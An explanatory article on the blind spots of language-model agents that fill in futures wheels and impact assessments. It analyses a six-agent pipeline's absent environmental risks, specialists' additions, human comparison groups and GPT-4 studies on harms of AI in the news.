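# What language model agents leave out when they map second and third order consequences

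## What are second and third order consequences, and how do language model agents map them?

Governments, companies and research groups that plan a change, such as a new product or law, often try to write down its effects in advance, along with what those effects will lead to. A consequence map is a branching record of these consequences and the causal links between them. People have drawn such maps in workshops since the early 1970s. More recently, researchers and software firms have given part of the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can fill a map with a hundred entries and still leave out the same kinds of consequence every time someone runs it. We need a few definitions to judge these omissions, and we can explain most of them with the example of a city that makes its buses free.

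### One change, three rings

The order of a consequence is the number of causal steps between it and the change. A first order consequence is a direct effect of the change. For example, when public transport becomes free, riders keep the money they used to pay in fares. A second order consequence is an effect of a first order one, such as riders spending that money in local shops. A third order consequence is an effect of a second order one, such as the shops hiring more staff.

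New York's city government has made roughly this argument. *Mamdani renews his push for free buses* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the city's Economic Development Corporation estimated that riders would save $873 million a year. Its president added that the savings could support 3,900 new jobs, but the corporation published no evidence for that number. Past fare receipts support much of the savings estimate, but the jobs figure is close to a guess because it lies two steps further along the chain of consequences.

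Other chains start from the same centre. In one, the transit agency loses its fare income. If nobody replaces the money, the agency cuts routes, and people without cars can no longer reach some jobs. Kansas City shows how hard it is to confirm such a chain. In June 2026, Hawley-Bates (2026) reported in *¿Viaja en autobús por el área de Kansas City?* that bus riders in the area would have to pay fares for the first time since 2020. Two months later, the transit agency was weeks away from cutting a quarter of its routes because of a budget shortfall, until the city found $8 million to prevent the cuts (Hawley-Bates, 2026, *Kansas City gave transit agency last-minute funds to stop drastic service cuts*). This sequence of events can't establish whether the years without fares helped cause the shortfall, but the link is plausible, which is enough to include it on a map.

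Three other properties of effects are relevant to what models miss. A delayed effect appears long after the change. A diffuse effect is spread across so many people or places that each bears little of it. A cross-domain effect occurs in a different field from the change, such as a health effect of a transport policy.

Cleaner air is both diffuse and cross-domain. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Is fare-free public transport effective in improving air quality?*, estimated that free public transport in the Chinese city of Fuzhou lowered fine particle pollution by 2.1% in the short run. No resident would notice a change of that size, but their back-of-the-envelope calculation put the health benefits for the whole city at about $479 million a year, six times the lost fares. If that is even roughly right, a map that covered only transport policy would have left out the largest item.

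Free fares could have a delayed effect on heart disease. People who used to walk would ride instead and move less, and decades later more of them would have heart disease. Walking fell sharply in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, after the city dropped fares for its residents in 2013. But Lightner, Ziegler and Prochnow (2026), in *Fare-free public transportation*, reviewed 45 studies of free fares and found more physical activity, especially among older adults. They also called for long-term research on chronic disease. The effect on heart disease therefore belongs on the map, but nobody yet knows whether it is a harm or a benefit.

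None of these properties depends on order. The entries in this table are illustrations, not findings:

| Effect of free buses | Order | Delayed | Diffuse | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stop takes a few seconds less, because nobody pays at the door | First | No | Yes | No |
| The city saves the cost of new ticket machines when the old ones wear out in ten years | First | Yes | No | No |
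| People with nowhere to sleep keep warm on night buses | First | No | No | Yes |
| Drivers switch to the bus, and the air gets slightly cleaner | Second | No | Yes | Yes |
| More people board, full buses leave passengers behind, and the next bus runs late | Third | No | No | No |
| Walkers switch to the bus, move less, and develop heart disease decades later | Third | Yes | No | Yes |

The late bus is three steps from the change but happens on the first morning, while the ticket machines are one step away but take ten years. Workshop guides tend to conflate order with time. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a one-page sheet for facilitators, makes the third ring optional and recommends it to groups that want to explore long-term consequences. A group that followed this advice could fill all three rings with events from the first month and believe it had covered the long term.

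A consequence's order also depends on how many steps someone divides the chain into. Cleaner air moves from second to third order if a participant inserts "there are fewer cars on the road" before it. To limit this, Bengston, Crabtree and Hujala (2020), in *Abrupt climate change*, told workshop participants to write only direct consequences of the previous entry, with "no noteworthy intervening events". The United Nations Development Programme, in *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, similarly tells its teams to assume that each entry comes true, ask what follows directly from it, and specify what changes, how and for whom. These rules help, but what counts as "noteworthy" is still a judgement, so two studies that both count third order consequences may not be counting quite the same thing.

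### The futures wheel

Most of these exercises are based on the futures wheel. Jerome Glenn invented it in 1971 as a graduate student at Antioch in New England, and it first appeared in print in spring 1972. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) calls it "a kind of structured brainstorming", which a group can do with pen and paper.

The leader of the session writes the change in the middle of the sheet and asks the group what necessarily goes with it. Each answer goes at the end of a short spoke, and together the answers form the first ring. The leader then asks the group to forget the item in the middle and to give the most likely effects of each entry in the first ring. For the buses, participants would now stop thinking about fares and consider only "the agency has less money" or "more people board". Their answers form the second ring, and the third ring grows out of the second in the same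 way. Some groups write everything down quickly and edit afterwards. Others admit an entry only if everyone finds it plausible, a practice that keeps out wild speculation. (It presumably also keeps out correct ideas that only one person in the room has had.)

The wheel's ring structure changes what people produce. In 2019, Bengston and colleagues ran a variant of the wheel about abrupt climate change with 32 participants at a forestry conference. Starting from 5 first order consequences, the participants wrote 41 second order and 178 third order ones. According to earlier work that Bengston and colleagues cite, unstructured brainstorming yields mostly first order consequences, a handful of second order ones and almost nothing beyond.

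Each first order entry in that workshop led to about 44 later ones on average, so omitting one removes a whole branch. If nobody writes "some people stop walking", nobody will reach heart disease two rings later by that route. To guard against this, the organisers had six people from different disciplines write 36 candidates for the first ring. Many turned out to be indirect, ambiguous or duplicates, and the organisers then chose 5 broad ones.

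Glenn acknowledges that a wheel is no better than the collective judgement of the people who fill it in, and that it can lead them to mistake a correlation for a cause. Nor does it show clearly how entries compare in timing or probability. Entries may also contradict each other, which Glenn considers a possible strength because a contradiction can show where the outcome depends on how people react.

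### How agents fill in the wheel

In this line of work, an agent is a language model instance with a role and a task. These systems are less independent than the word "agent" suggests. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, describe their agents as stand-ins for human participants, with no autonomy and no lasting memory. Prompts determine what each agent sees and how it should respond. Their pipeline, which they ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, is a good example of the general design.

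A person supplies a short description of a change, such as "the city abolishes fares on all bus routes". Fröhling and colleagues used descriptions of AI products. Six agents receive the description, and a prompt assigns each one a persona, meaning an attitude, profession or identity. In this study, each persona was a single word, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In round one, each agent lists immediate consequences. In round two, it receives the description and its own first order consequences, and writes what would follow from them. In round three, it receives the whole chain and writes the consequence for society at large. Agents don't see each other's entries in any round.

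Next, each agent labels its final consequences as risks, benefits or unclear, and only the risks go on to the next step. Another model then combines the agents' lists into a single list without duplicates. It starts with the first agent's list, goes through the others in turn, and adds only the risks that are not already there.

A consequence can be lost at any of these stages, and the final list does not show the loss. The agents may never write it down. They may write it in round one as a first order consequence that leads to nothing dramatic, and then it does not reach the final list as its own entry. The sorting step drops it if an agent judges it a benefit, as could easily happen with "more people ride instead of walking". Or the model that removes duplicates may merge two consequences that a bus rider would consider separate, such as the loss of night routes and the loss of suburban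 ones.

Many of these exercises also sort consequences with a scheme called PESTEL, whose six categories are political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. The European Commission uses a similar scheme, without the legal category, while participants are still writing. Each participant has to add one or two impacts per category, so an empty category is obvious at once. Fröhling and colleagues instead had a model assign PESTEL labels after they had collected all the risks. Labels added at that stage can show that a list is lopsided, but they don't supply the missing risks. The categories are also coarse, so a map can have several environmental entries and none about air.

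### What a missing entry costs

People already use these tools outside research. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) names two commercial foresight platforms that combine AI with the futures wheel: Futures Platform and a 4Strat product that the European Commission uses. Companies also use language models to help fill in impact assessments, which set out a system's likely benefits and harms. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessment for some AI systems, which adds to the demand. Govers and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether the AI in the commercial platforms improves the assessments.

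For people who rely on such a map, a missing entry is worse than a wrong one because it is harder to notice. If the bus map claims that free fares will bankrupt the bicycle industry, a reviewer can simply strike that out. If the map leaves out air quality, the reviewer will notice only if they already have the idea, and people often commission a map because they don't trust themselves to think of everything. Reviewers do sometimes fill gaps. In the 2026 experiment, seven specialists who read the agents' lists added 19 risks of their own, though that depended on which specialists took part. Wrong entries also become a serious problem when there are hundreds of them, because they will wear out any reviewer.

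A consequence missing from one run may have been left out by chance, since language models produce different text each time and the next run may include it. A blind spot is a kind of consequence that stays missing or rare over repeated runs of the same prompt.

To show what a map leaves out, one must compare it with a reference list, which is an independent list of consequences from, for example, a panel of experts or published research. Recall is the share of the reference list that the map contains. If a panel lists 50 consequences of free buses and the map contains 35 of them, recall is 70%.

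That number depends on how complete the panel's list is. No complete list of the consequences of anything exists, and Bengston and colleagues concede that no futures method can identify every future problem and opportunity. But suppose free buses had exactly 100 consequences worth knowing, the panel found 50 of them, and the map held 40, including 35 of the panel's. Measured recall would be 70%, while true recall would be 40%. If the map and the panel had missed things independently, the map would have held about 20 of the panel's 50, and measured recall would have been close to the correct 40%. When a model and its judges overlook the same things, the model looks better than it is. Any claim that a model omits something, or doesn't, is therefore relative to some reference list.

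Published research is not a neutral reference either. Of the 45 studies of free fares that Lightner and colleagues reviewed, 34 reported transport outcomes and only 11 reported health outcomes. A reference list built from that literature would include many effects on ridership but few on disease, and a map with the same imbalance would score well against it. The review also covered only work published before August 2023, so it left out the air quality result from Fuzhou, which was published later.

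A more basic problem with human panels is that people miss distant effects too. Fröhling and colleagues summarise decades of psychology showing that people undervalue outcomes far in the future, misjudge feedback and accumulation in laboratory simulations of complex systems, and neglect rare catastrophes. The more remote an event seems, the more abstractly people think about it, until they no longer consider the mechanism that would cause it. These are the effects one would most want in a reference list. So when an agent lists a remote consequence that no human participant mentioned, the model may be wrong or the human list may be incomplete, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

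## What did agents miss when they mapped the consequences of four AI products?

The six-agent pipeline that Fröhling and colleagues built also provides some of the most direct evidence of what agents leave out. They presented it in April 2026 at CHI, an academic conference on human–computer interaction. Their main question was whether agents can list the wider risks of new AI products as well as people can, and they found that agents broadly can. They also published their prompts, most of the lists and many tables, so anyone can check what the lists lack. The agents wrote almost nothing about the environment. Seven specialists who read the lists thought other things were missing too, though the evidence for those is weaker.

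### Four products, thirty runs each

All four products offer some kind of personal support. A chatbot companion talks to lonely people at any hour. A soft toy with built-in AI answers science questions from children aged 5 to 12. A griefbot imitates a dead relative, using old messages and other records. A "death app" would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. Companion chatbots are already widely used, while the death app is only an idea that an art exhibition presented in 2024.

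The researchers chose these four products from 13 candidates, partly by asking which could plausibly affect society at large, which ruled out AI exoskeletons for workers. None of the four is a factory, power grid or farm, so the results may not carry over to things like that. The researchers also looked only at how people would use each product, and left out risks that come from the capabilities of the underlying model, whatever product it powers.

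In a pilot, more than 90% of the third order consequences were risks. The researchers wanted a more balanced range, so they gave each of the six agents a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They also tried a fourth round but dropped it as redundant, because the agents had already reached society-wide consequences by the third.

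To choose a model, the researchers ran three candidates ten times each on the same prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 84 consequences per run. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 81, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, averaged 122. They picked GPT-4.1 mini anyway because it was about four times faster than GPT-5 and cost roughly 75 times less per run. All three models were out of date by late 2026.

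In the main experiment, the pipeline ran 30 times per product. One chatbot run, for example, produced 19 first order, 60 second order and 100 third order consequences. The toy had the fewest third order consequences, with an average of 86 per run, and the griefbot had the most, with 110. The agents labelled 32 of the toy's consequences and 58 of the griefbot's as risks. Removing duplicates left 27 risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

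That last step left similar items in place because the model was prompted to flag only items "with exactly the same meaning". The toy's final list still has three entries about poor critical thinking, and 12 of the 21 risks printed for the chatbot mention mental health.

### An empty category

Another OpenAI model, o3, then put each risk on the final lists into one PESTEL category. The counts for the agents' risks came out like this:

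| Product | Political | Economic | Social | Technological | Environmental | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| AI toy | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Griefbot | 1 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 32 |
| Death app | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 26 |
| All four | 7 (6%) | 7 (6%) | 62 (56%) | 9 (8%) | 0 | 25 (23%) | 110 |

More than half of the risks are social, and more than three quarters of the toy's risks are. Five of the seven political risks belong to the death app, which is unsurprising because many governments forbid the practice. The lists include few political or economic risks and no environmental ones.

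Fröhling and colleagues found environmental impacts "almost entirely absent" from the nearly 2,900 consequences, good and bad, that the three models wrote in the ten-run trials, and found none in the final lists from GPT-4.1 mini. So an environmental consequence probably appeared now and then in the trials. The paper gives no count for them, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 did slightly better than the other two models. GPT-5 wrote about 50% more consequences than either of them, but environmental impacts were evidently still mostly missing.

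Labelling does not explain why the count of environmental risks was zero. The instructions to o3 allowed only one category per risk, defined "environmental" as climate, weather, natural disasters and climate change concerns, and put environmental law under "political", so a risk about discarded toys might well have been put in another category. But 103 of the 110 risks are printed in full, and none of them mentions energy, water, waste, pollution or climate. The word "ecosystems" occurs twice, both times after "digital".

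The prompt is a more plausible explanation. In round three, it called for "systemic" consequences and included a definition adapted from European rules. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk by its impact on the market or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That list doesn't include the environment, although the same article counts serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident". The agents therefore worked from a definition that left out the environment, and they left it out of their answers too.

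The prompt's wording clearly influenced the agents' output. The prompt refers to "international markets" where the law refers to the Union market, and 15 of the 31 risks printed for the griefbot contain some form of "international", "global" or "worldwide". An agent that followed these instructions closely would have had to describe a discarded toy as a market or health problem, or leave it out.

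I doubt that the definition explains everything, since "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover pollution. But all three models received identical prompts, so the comparison between them can't separate a habit of the models from an effect of the wording. Fröhling and colleagues suspect both the prompts and the training data. Rerunning the pipeline with the environment added to the definition would be a cheap way to find out, and they suggest prompts that ask for each PESTEL category by name. (In a later experiment with human teams, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested a different remedy and did get more environmental risks.)

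A sensible analyst could rank the environmental harm of these products well below their effects on mental health, since three are software and the fourth is a soft toy. That would justify leaving environmental harm out of a short list of priorities, but the agents' lists are not short. One entry for the toy is that "widespread cultural myopia" leads to international conflicts, so the agents could also have included the environmental harm from its batteries.

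The 110 risks alone can't establish that agents consistently leave this gap, because the risks seem to come from a single run per product. The average griefbot run ended with 47 risks, but the list that people rated has 32. For the chatbot, the researchers describe one run in which removing duplicates cut 27 risks to 25, the same number as in the chatbot's list.

The ten-run trials and the mix of categories are better evidence. The mix barely changed over the 30 runs (the average similarity was above 0.95), although one stray environmental risk would hardly have moved that score. Together, the two make it fairly safe to say that environmental consequences were rare under these prompts with these models, but not that they never appeared.

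The paper gives the number of rated risks as 103 in some places and 110 in others. The two figures are consistent if the raters saw 110 risks and judged 103 of them to be systemic. The printed lists contain those 103.

### What seven specialists added

Counting risks by category can't reveal a risk missing from a category that already contains others. To find such gaps, Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven people they call "domain leaders", two about the toy, three about the griefbot and two about the death app. "Leaders" overstates their seniority, since four were doctoral students, but all seven worked on relevant subjects, such as mourning practices, palliative care or how children use technology. Each went through a list of risks, set aside those that seemed unclear or not systemic, and then named what was missing.

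The specialists liked the lists on the whole and described them as comprehensive. One said that "there were a few risks that I never thought about in this way". They accepted about three quarters of the agents' risks as systemic. They found some of the rest too generic, such as data breaches, which can happen with any AI product, and saw no believable link between others and the product. One specialist asked whether anyone could really trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots.

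The specialists' 19 additions were these:

| Product | Risks that the specialists added |
|---|---|
| AI toy | A child reports abuse only to the toy, and no adult hears of it; children grieve when a toy breaks or its maker discontinues it; mass production burdens the environment, partly through electronic waste; some cultures push back against girls who take up science; new kinds of attachment change emotional norms; generations find it harder to understand each other |
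| Griefbot | Griefbots take over funeral arrangements and legal steps; people stop turning to others for help; someone uses data about a death for blackmail; people talk less openly about death; shallow or exploitative mourning customs spread; the product is so flexible that nobody can foresee its effects |
| Death app | Black and grey markets grow; governments use the app to pressure vulnerable groups; harms fall unequally on women and men; eugenics becomes normal; death becomes a commodity; an assisted dying industry splits off from healthcare; policy debates overlook how people actually experience dying |

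Only one of the 19 additions, electronic waste, is environmental. The agents left that category empty, but even if they had filled it perfectly, they would still have missed the abused child. Most of the other additions would probably count as social, which was already the fullest category.

Some of the 19 are weaker evidence of an omission than others. One is that nobody can foresee the effects of a griefbot, which is more a comment on the exercise than a consequence, and I think the same is true of the complaint about policy debates. Others overlap with what the agents wrote. The agents' list for the death app includes "vulnerable populations face systemic coercion pressures", and another entry mentions more illegal activity. Those are close to the specialists' points about governments and black markets.

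Even so, the agents wrote that vulnerable people face pressure, while the specialist wrote who applies it and with what. This difference recurs throughout the table. For the toy, the agents wrote that "child developmental monitoring becomes ineffective at scale". The specialist asked what happens if a child tells the toy that someone is harming them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. A toy company could act on the specialist's question right away, but it is hard to think what anyone would do about the agents' statement.

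Most of the additions describe a mechanism in which a particular person does something, or fails to do it, and harm follows. Writing them requires knowing some ordinary facts, such as that child protection often begins when a child tells an adult, that companies stop supporting old products, and that somebody has to arrange the funeral. Several of the additions are also about things that stop happening, such as asking for help or talking about death. Agents may be worse at noticing such absences, but there are too few examples to tell.

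Fröhling and colleagues attribute the additions to lived experience. That fits some of them, but others look more like professional knowledge or common sense about incentives. For example, the specialist who predicted a grey market in pharmaceuticals did not need experience of buying from one. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because professional knowledge is much easier to put into a prompt or a document than lived experience.

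The comparison was also unfair to the agents in at least two ways. They worked from a description a few sentences long, while the specialists had a fuller one that covered the product's known limitations and the setting in which people would use it. The specialists also had three pictures. One of the toy's pictures showed it in its packaging, which may have made it easier to think about where the box and the toy would end up.

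The round three prompt also discouraged answers as concrete as the specialists' examples. The agents had to give a consequence at the scale of markets or society, with a single impact, in an easily understandable phrase. An agent could have written in round two that children confide in the toy instead of their parents, then changed this to something about "relational dysfunctions" in round three, as the instructions more or less required. The specialists would have seen only the round three version.

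Finally, if each list came from a single run, the specialists did not see the other 29. The number of different risks kept growing as the researchers pooled more runs and levelled off only after about 20, so some of the 19 may appear in the runs the specialists didn't see. One could check this by searching all three rings of all 30 runs for each of the 19, but Fröhling and colleagues don't report such a search. Until someone does it, we can only suspect that the agents missed these mechanisms, although the missing environmental risks were measured.

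The specialists' coverage also had gaps. None of them was an economist or an environmental scientist, and the interviews did not cover the chatbot. None of the printed lists from agents, participants or specialists includes the electricity that data centres use to run these products, but that omission doesn't show that the electricity is unimportant.

### How people did at the same task

The researchers also asked 84 people in the United States to fill in a futures wheel on a screen. Half were laypeople and half had relevant jobs: teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, doctors and nurses for the death app, and software and design professionals for the chatbot. Each person worked alone. Forty-eight had no help, while the other 36 could ask an AI about directions they might have missed or press a button for suggestions. Each group had six people per product, and their entries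 went through the same sorting and deduplication as the agents' entries.

Without AI, the experts listed 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20, while the agents listed 25 to 32. With AI, the groups listed 13 to 33, which mostly closed the gap. But the risks people listed were still much smaller in scale than the agents'. People wrote that "sales could go down", that children might lose friends, or that a griefbot "could skew actual memories".

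According to the category tables, the 84 laypeople and experts also listed no environmental risks, even when they could ask an AI what they had missed. If their lists had been the only reference, the agents would have appeared to have no environmental gap. Only a specialist exposed it, perhaps with the help of a picture of a box.

If the rated lists came from single runs, the study compared six agents with six people, so the common worry that 30 runs would beat one human session applies less here. The repeated runs show that the agents' omissions are stable. Nobody repeated the human sessions, and six other teachers might have thought of electronic waste immediately, so the human gaps can't yet count as blind spots.

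The agents' clearest advantage was that a larger share of their risks were systemic. Depending on the product, the share was 84% to 100%. Among people without AI, it was as low as 12% (the experts' risks for the griefbot), although all seven of the experts' risks for the death app were systemic.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it was. The tables also give the share of individual ratings in which a risk was judged systemic. For the griefbot, this was 78% for the agents and 52% for people without AI. For the toy it was 86% and 68%, and for the death app 78% and 63%. The researchers presumably classified each risk by the majority of its raters, which would make a risk count as not systemic even if almost half of them called it systemic.

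The agents' prompt also contained the definition of "systemic", and the raters judged every risk by essentially the same definition. The description of the screen shown to people mentions prompts for each round but no such definition. If people did not have it, part of the agents' lead comes from having the definition the raters used. The researchers also kept only raters who said yes when asked whether a certain example was systemic. That is a reasonable check of comprehension, but it excludes people who apply the term strictly. Fröhling and colleagues concede that the definition may have narrowed the raters' perspective.

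Several of their other statements about the risks people identified do not match their tables. They write that raters judged these risks more likely and more severe than the agents'. In the tables of expert ratings, the agents' griefbot risks score higher on likelihood, at 3.71 out of 5 against 3.12 for people without AI, and the likelihood scores for the toy and the death app are nearly tied. The agents' risks score higher on severity for all three products.

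The text also puts the novelty and originality of human risks between 1 and 2.3, but the tables show scores between 2.7 and 3.4. In the tables, the human risks for the toy score slightly higher than the agents' risks on both measures. The statements in the text may be based on the ratings of the seven specialists, which the tables leave out, but the ratings of the 290 experts deserve more weight.

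People did raise political and economic concerns, so the claim that they raised none is wrong under any interpretation. The tables show 13 economic and 2 political risks among those that people wrote without AI, and the list for the griefbot includes "people could lose their jobs".

The printed lists attribute 14, 14, 18 and 20 risks for the four products to laypeople and experts together, but the category table gives the same totals for laypeople alone. At least one of these is mislabelled, and it's hard to tell which. The contrast between agents and people still holds, but I would not rely on any finding about how laypeople differ from experts.

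The tables support a more modest case for the human lists. Raters said they would need to learn much less to engage with the human risks, and they considered the human risks for the toy and the death app more specific to the product. They rated the agents' risks more useful for policy for the griefbot, by almost a full point out of five, but not for the toy. These ratings fit the specialists' additions, which suggest that the agents cover many topics but only in general terms.

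The raters filled in more than 3,300 rating cards, but none of the cards had a question about missing risks. Each card showed one risk that somebody had already listed, and the raters judged how likely, severe, novel or useful it was. The average scores might have looked much the same if the agents had also left out every legal risk. The only evidence about omissions is the counts by category and the seven interviews.

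## Do other impact-listing and scenario-writing studies find the same gaps?

The count of zero environmental risks came from one pipeline, one set of prompts and four products. If it reflects a general tendency of language models, it should recur when other researchers give other models a similar task. Three experiments are similar enough to compare. In one, GPT-4 wrote short stories about the harms of AI in the news. In another, several models each named one harm for each of several hundred technologies. In the third, teams of people brainstormed with or without a model's help. No model filled in a whole futures wheel by itself in any of these experiments. The first two date from 2024 and show what GPT-4 left out then, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

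### A hundred stories about AI and the news

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, wanted to know whether people would expect a transparency rule in the EU AI Act to reduce the harms of AI-generated news. They planned to have GPT-4 write a story about each harm and rewrite it as if the rule were in force, and then to ask people to rate both versions. First, they checked which harms GPT-4 would come up with from only a broad theme.

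For this they used a reference list that people had written without help from a model. In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) had collected stories about the future of AI in the news from 119 residents of the European Union, including news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and used them to build a taxonomy of 50 types of impact under ten themes.

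Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten stories per theme. Two of the researchers then marked which of the theme's types appeared in each story:

| Theme | Types that appeared (stories out of ten) | Types that never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Machine autonomy (10), loss of control (3) | Loss of orientation |
| Education | Critical engagement (2) | Literacy |
| Labour | Mostly unemployment and job loss | At least one of competition, lost revenue and changing job roles |
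| Legal rights | Legal actions (3) | Copyright, freedom of expression, lack of regulation |
| Media quality | Credibility (6), sensationalism (6), accuracy (5), clickbait (4), lack of fact-checking (4), reframing (3), journalistic integrity (2), several others (1 each) | Attribution, explainability, the line between journalism and advertising |
| Political | Manipulation (9), misinformation (8), political consequences (disputed) | Opinion monopoly |
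| Security | Hacking (6) | Cybersecurity |
| Social cohesion | Polarisation (9), social divide (9), real-world conflicts (6), dissatisfaction (1) | Discrimination |
| Trustworthiness | Mistrust (7), telling fact from fiction (5), information chaos (2), media fatigue (1), overreliance on AI (1) | None |
| Well-being | Mental harm (9), addiction (2), reputation (2) | Physical harm |

The entry for political consequences is disputed because the paper's heat map shows one story in ten, while its text gives eight or nine.

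Trustworthiness was the only theme in which the stories covered every type, and at least 13 of the 50 types never appeared. In most themes, one or two types accounted for nearly all the stories. Nine of the ten well-being stories described mental harm, and none described physical harm. Most of the education stories were about students learning about fake news, and only two dealt with a loss of critical engagement.

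With only ten stories per theme, any single zero in this table is weak evidence. If GPT-4 put physical harm into 26% of its well-being stories, a batch of ten would still lack it about one time in twenty, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The zeros are stronger evidence together, because if all 50 types had a true rate of 26%, one would expect two or three zeros, and there were at least 13.

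The comparison also favours the people. The taxonomy pools everything that 119 writers thought of, and Barnett and colleagues don't compare how often people and GPT-4 mentioned each type. Suppose only one of the 119 had written about opinion monopolies. Ten new writers would then have had about an 8% chance of mentioning them again, so ten stories by people could easily have shown the same gap. (GPT-4 did have one advantage, since its prompt named the theme and the people got no list of impacts to start from.)

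Some zeros are partly due to labeling. Six security stories featured hacking, but none counted as cybersecurity. The stories about legal rights mostly discussed privacy, which is not one of the 50 types, so GPT-4 got no credit for raising it.

### Naming the missing types

Because the stories were so lopsided, Barnett and colleagues changed the prompt to name each type. They generated three stories for each of the 50 types, using prompts that differed only in the type's name and theme. Two of the researchers then checked whether each story depicted the intended harm, and only the 39 types with at least two passing stories stayed in the study.

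GPT-4 often wrote about a type of harm when asked for it by name. It did so for six of the 12 absent types named in the table above: loss of orientation, literacy, copyright, the line between journalism and advertising, opinion monopoly and cybersecurity. It also did so for all five labour types, although lost revenue took many attempts. Without a specific request, it had rarely or never written about these harms.

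The other six were still missing: freedom of expression, lack of regulation, attribution, explainability, discrimination and physical harm. When prompted for physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia every time. Barnett and colleagues suspect that content moderation blocked stories about discrimination, and that attribution and explainability were too abstract.

The remaining five topics failed the check even though they had all appeared at least once before. Machine autonomy had appeared in all ten stories when the prompt named only the theme, but it failed when the prompt asked for it directly. The other four were legal actions, reframing, reputation and accountability. So failing the check doesn't prove that GPT-4 couldn't write about a topic.

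The instructions may explain some of the failures. They called for a story of about 300 words that did not state the harm explicitly and in which the characters did not reflect on it. A reader could easily miss a lack of accountability in a story like that. The instructions also said not to propose new policies, which may have discouraged GPT-4 from writing about the lack of regulation.

These omissions affected the policy results. The 234 raters saw only stories about the 39 types that had passed, and gave the original stories an average plausibility score of 3.94 out of 5. Legal rights showed the largest drop in perceived severity of any theme once the transparency rule was in force, but copyright was the only one of the four legal types left. Someone who read only the results by theme might conclude that the rule does a lot for legal rights in general, even though the raters saw no stories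 about freedom of expression.

### One harm per technology

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) used news reports as its reference. The researchers collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 news sites in 30 countries. About a fifth mentioned negative impacts. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to condense each of those articles into a neutral description of the technology and a list of the harms reported. This produced 37,689 pairs, each with one description and one harm. They set aside 514 pairs for testing.

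They compared two kinds of model. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them to follow requests, as chatbots do. The other two, GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B, had no such training. The researchers instead fine-tuned them on the news, which means they trained them further on about 32,000 of the pairs. Each model then wrote one harm for each of the 514 test descriptions, and the researchers sorted the results into ten categories drawn from the news reports. These are the shares for seven of them:

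| Category | News reports | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0 | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
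| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0 | 0 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 never listed a harm about AI-generated content, such as difficulty telling fake images from real ones, or about the safety of autonomous systems, such as crashes. Mistral-7B-Instruct never listed one about AI-generated content or AI governance. The fine-tuned models covered all ten categories.

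One test description was about driverless cars, which companies were trying out in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Los Angeles. In the description, the cars obey traffic rules and share the road with the public. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct both answered that professional drivers would lose their jobs. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered that the cars might be less cautious than human drivers and cause more accidents.

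These results don't show whether GPT-4 overlooked crashes, because the prompt asked for "a single negative impact" in one sentence and GPT-4 answered only once per description. In a longer list, crashes might have come second or might not have appeared at all. Similarly, if 500 transport planners were each asked for one drawback of free buses and all of them named lost fare income, it wouldn't follow that none had thought of crowding.

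This also limits the comparison with futures wheels, where agents write dozens of consequences and the question is what they still leave out. A first choice still matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for the main risk and stops there. The first choice here, unemployment among taxi drivers, wasn't the most immediate effect of driverless cars, since a crash is at least as direct.

The missing categories are also small. AI-generated content and autonomous system safety together account for about 16 of the 514 news harms. The zero out of 514 is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because GPT-4 would hardly list a car crash in response to a description of a chatbot. Only the descriptions of cars, drones and similar machines gave it a real opportunity, and Allaham and Diakopoulos don't say how many of those there were.

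The gap is larger for AI governance, with about 37 harms from the news and 4 from GPT-4. However, many entries in that category are hardly consequences. For one description of AI, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B wrote that a global regulatory framework was needed, while GPT-4 wrote that people could use the technology to spread fake news. GPT-4's answer better fits the request for a negative impact. The researchers judged that all of GPT-4's answers were negative impacts, but that 9% of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's and 15% of GPT-3's were not.

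The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they were trained on the same collection of news reports that supplied the categories. The researchers appear to have split the data by pair rather than by article. If so, a description in the test set could also have been in the training set, paired with a different harm from the same article.

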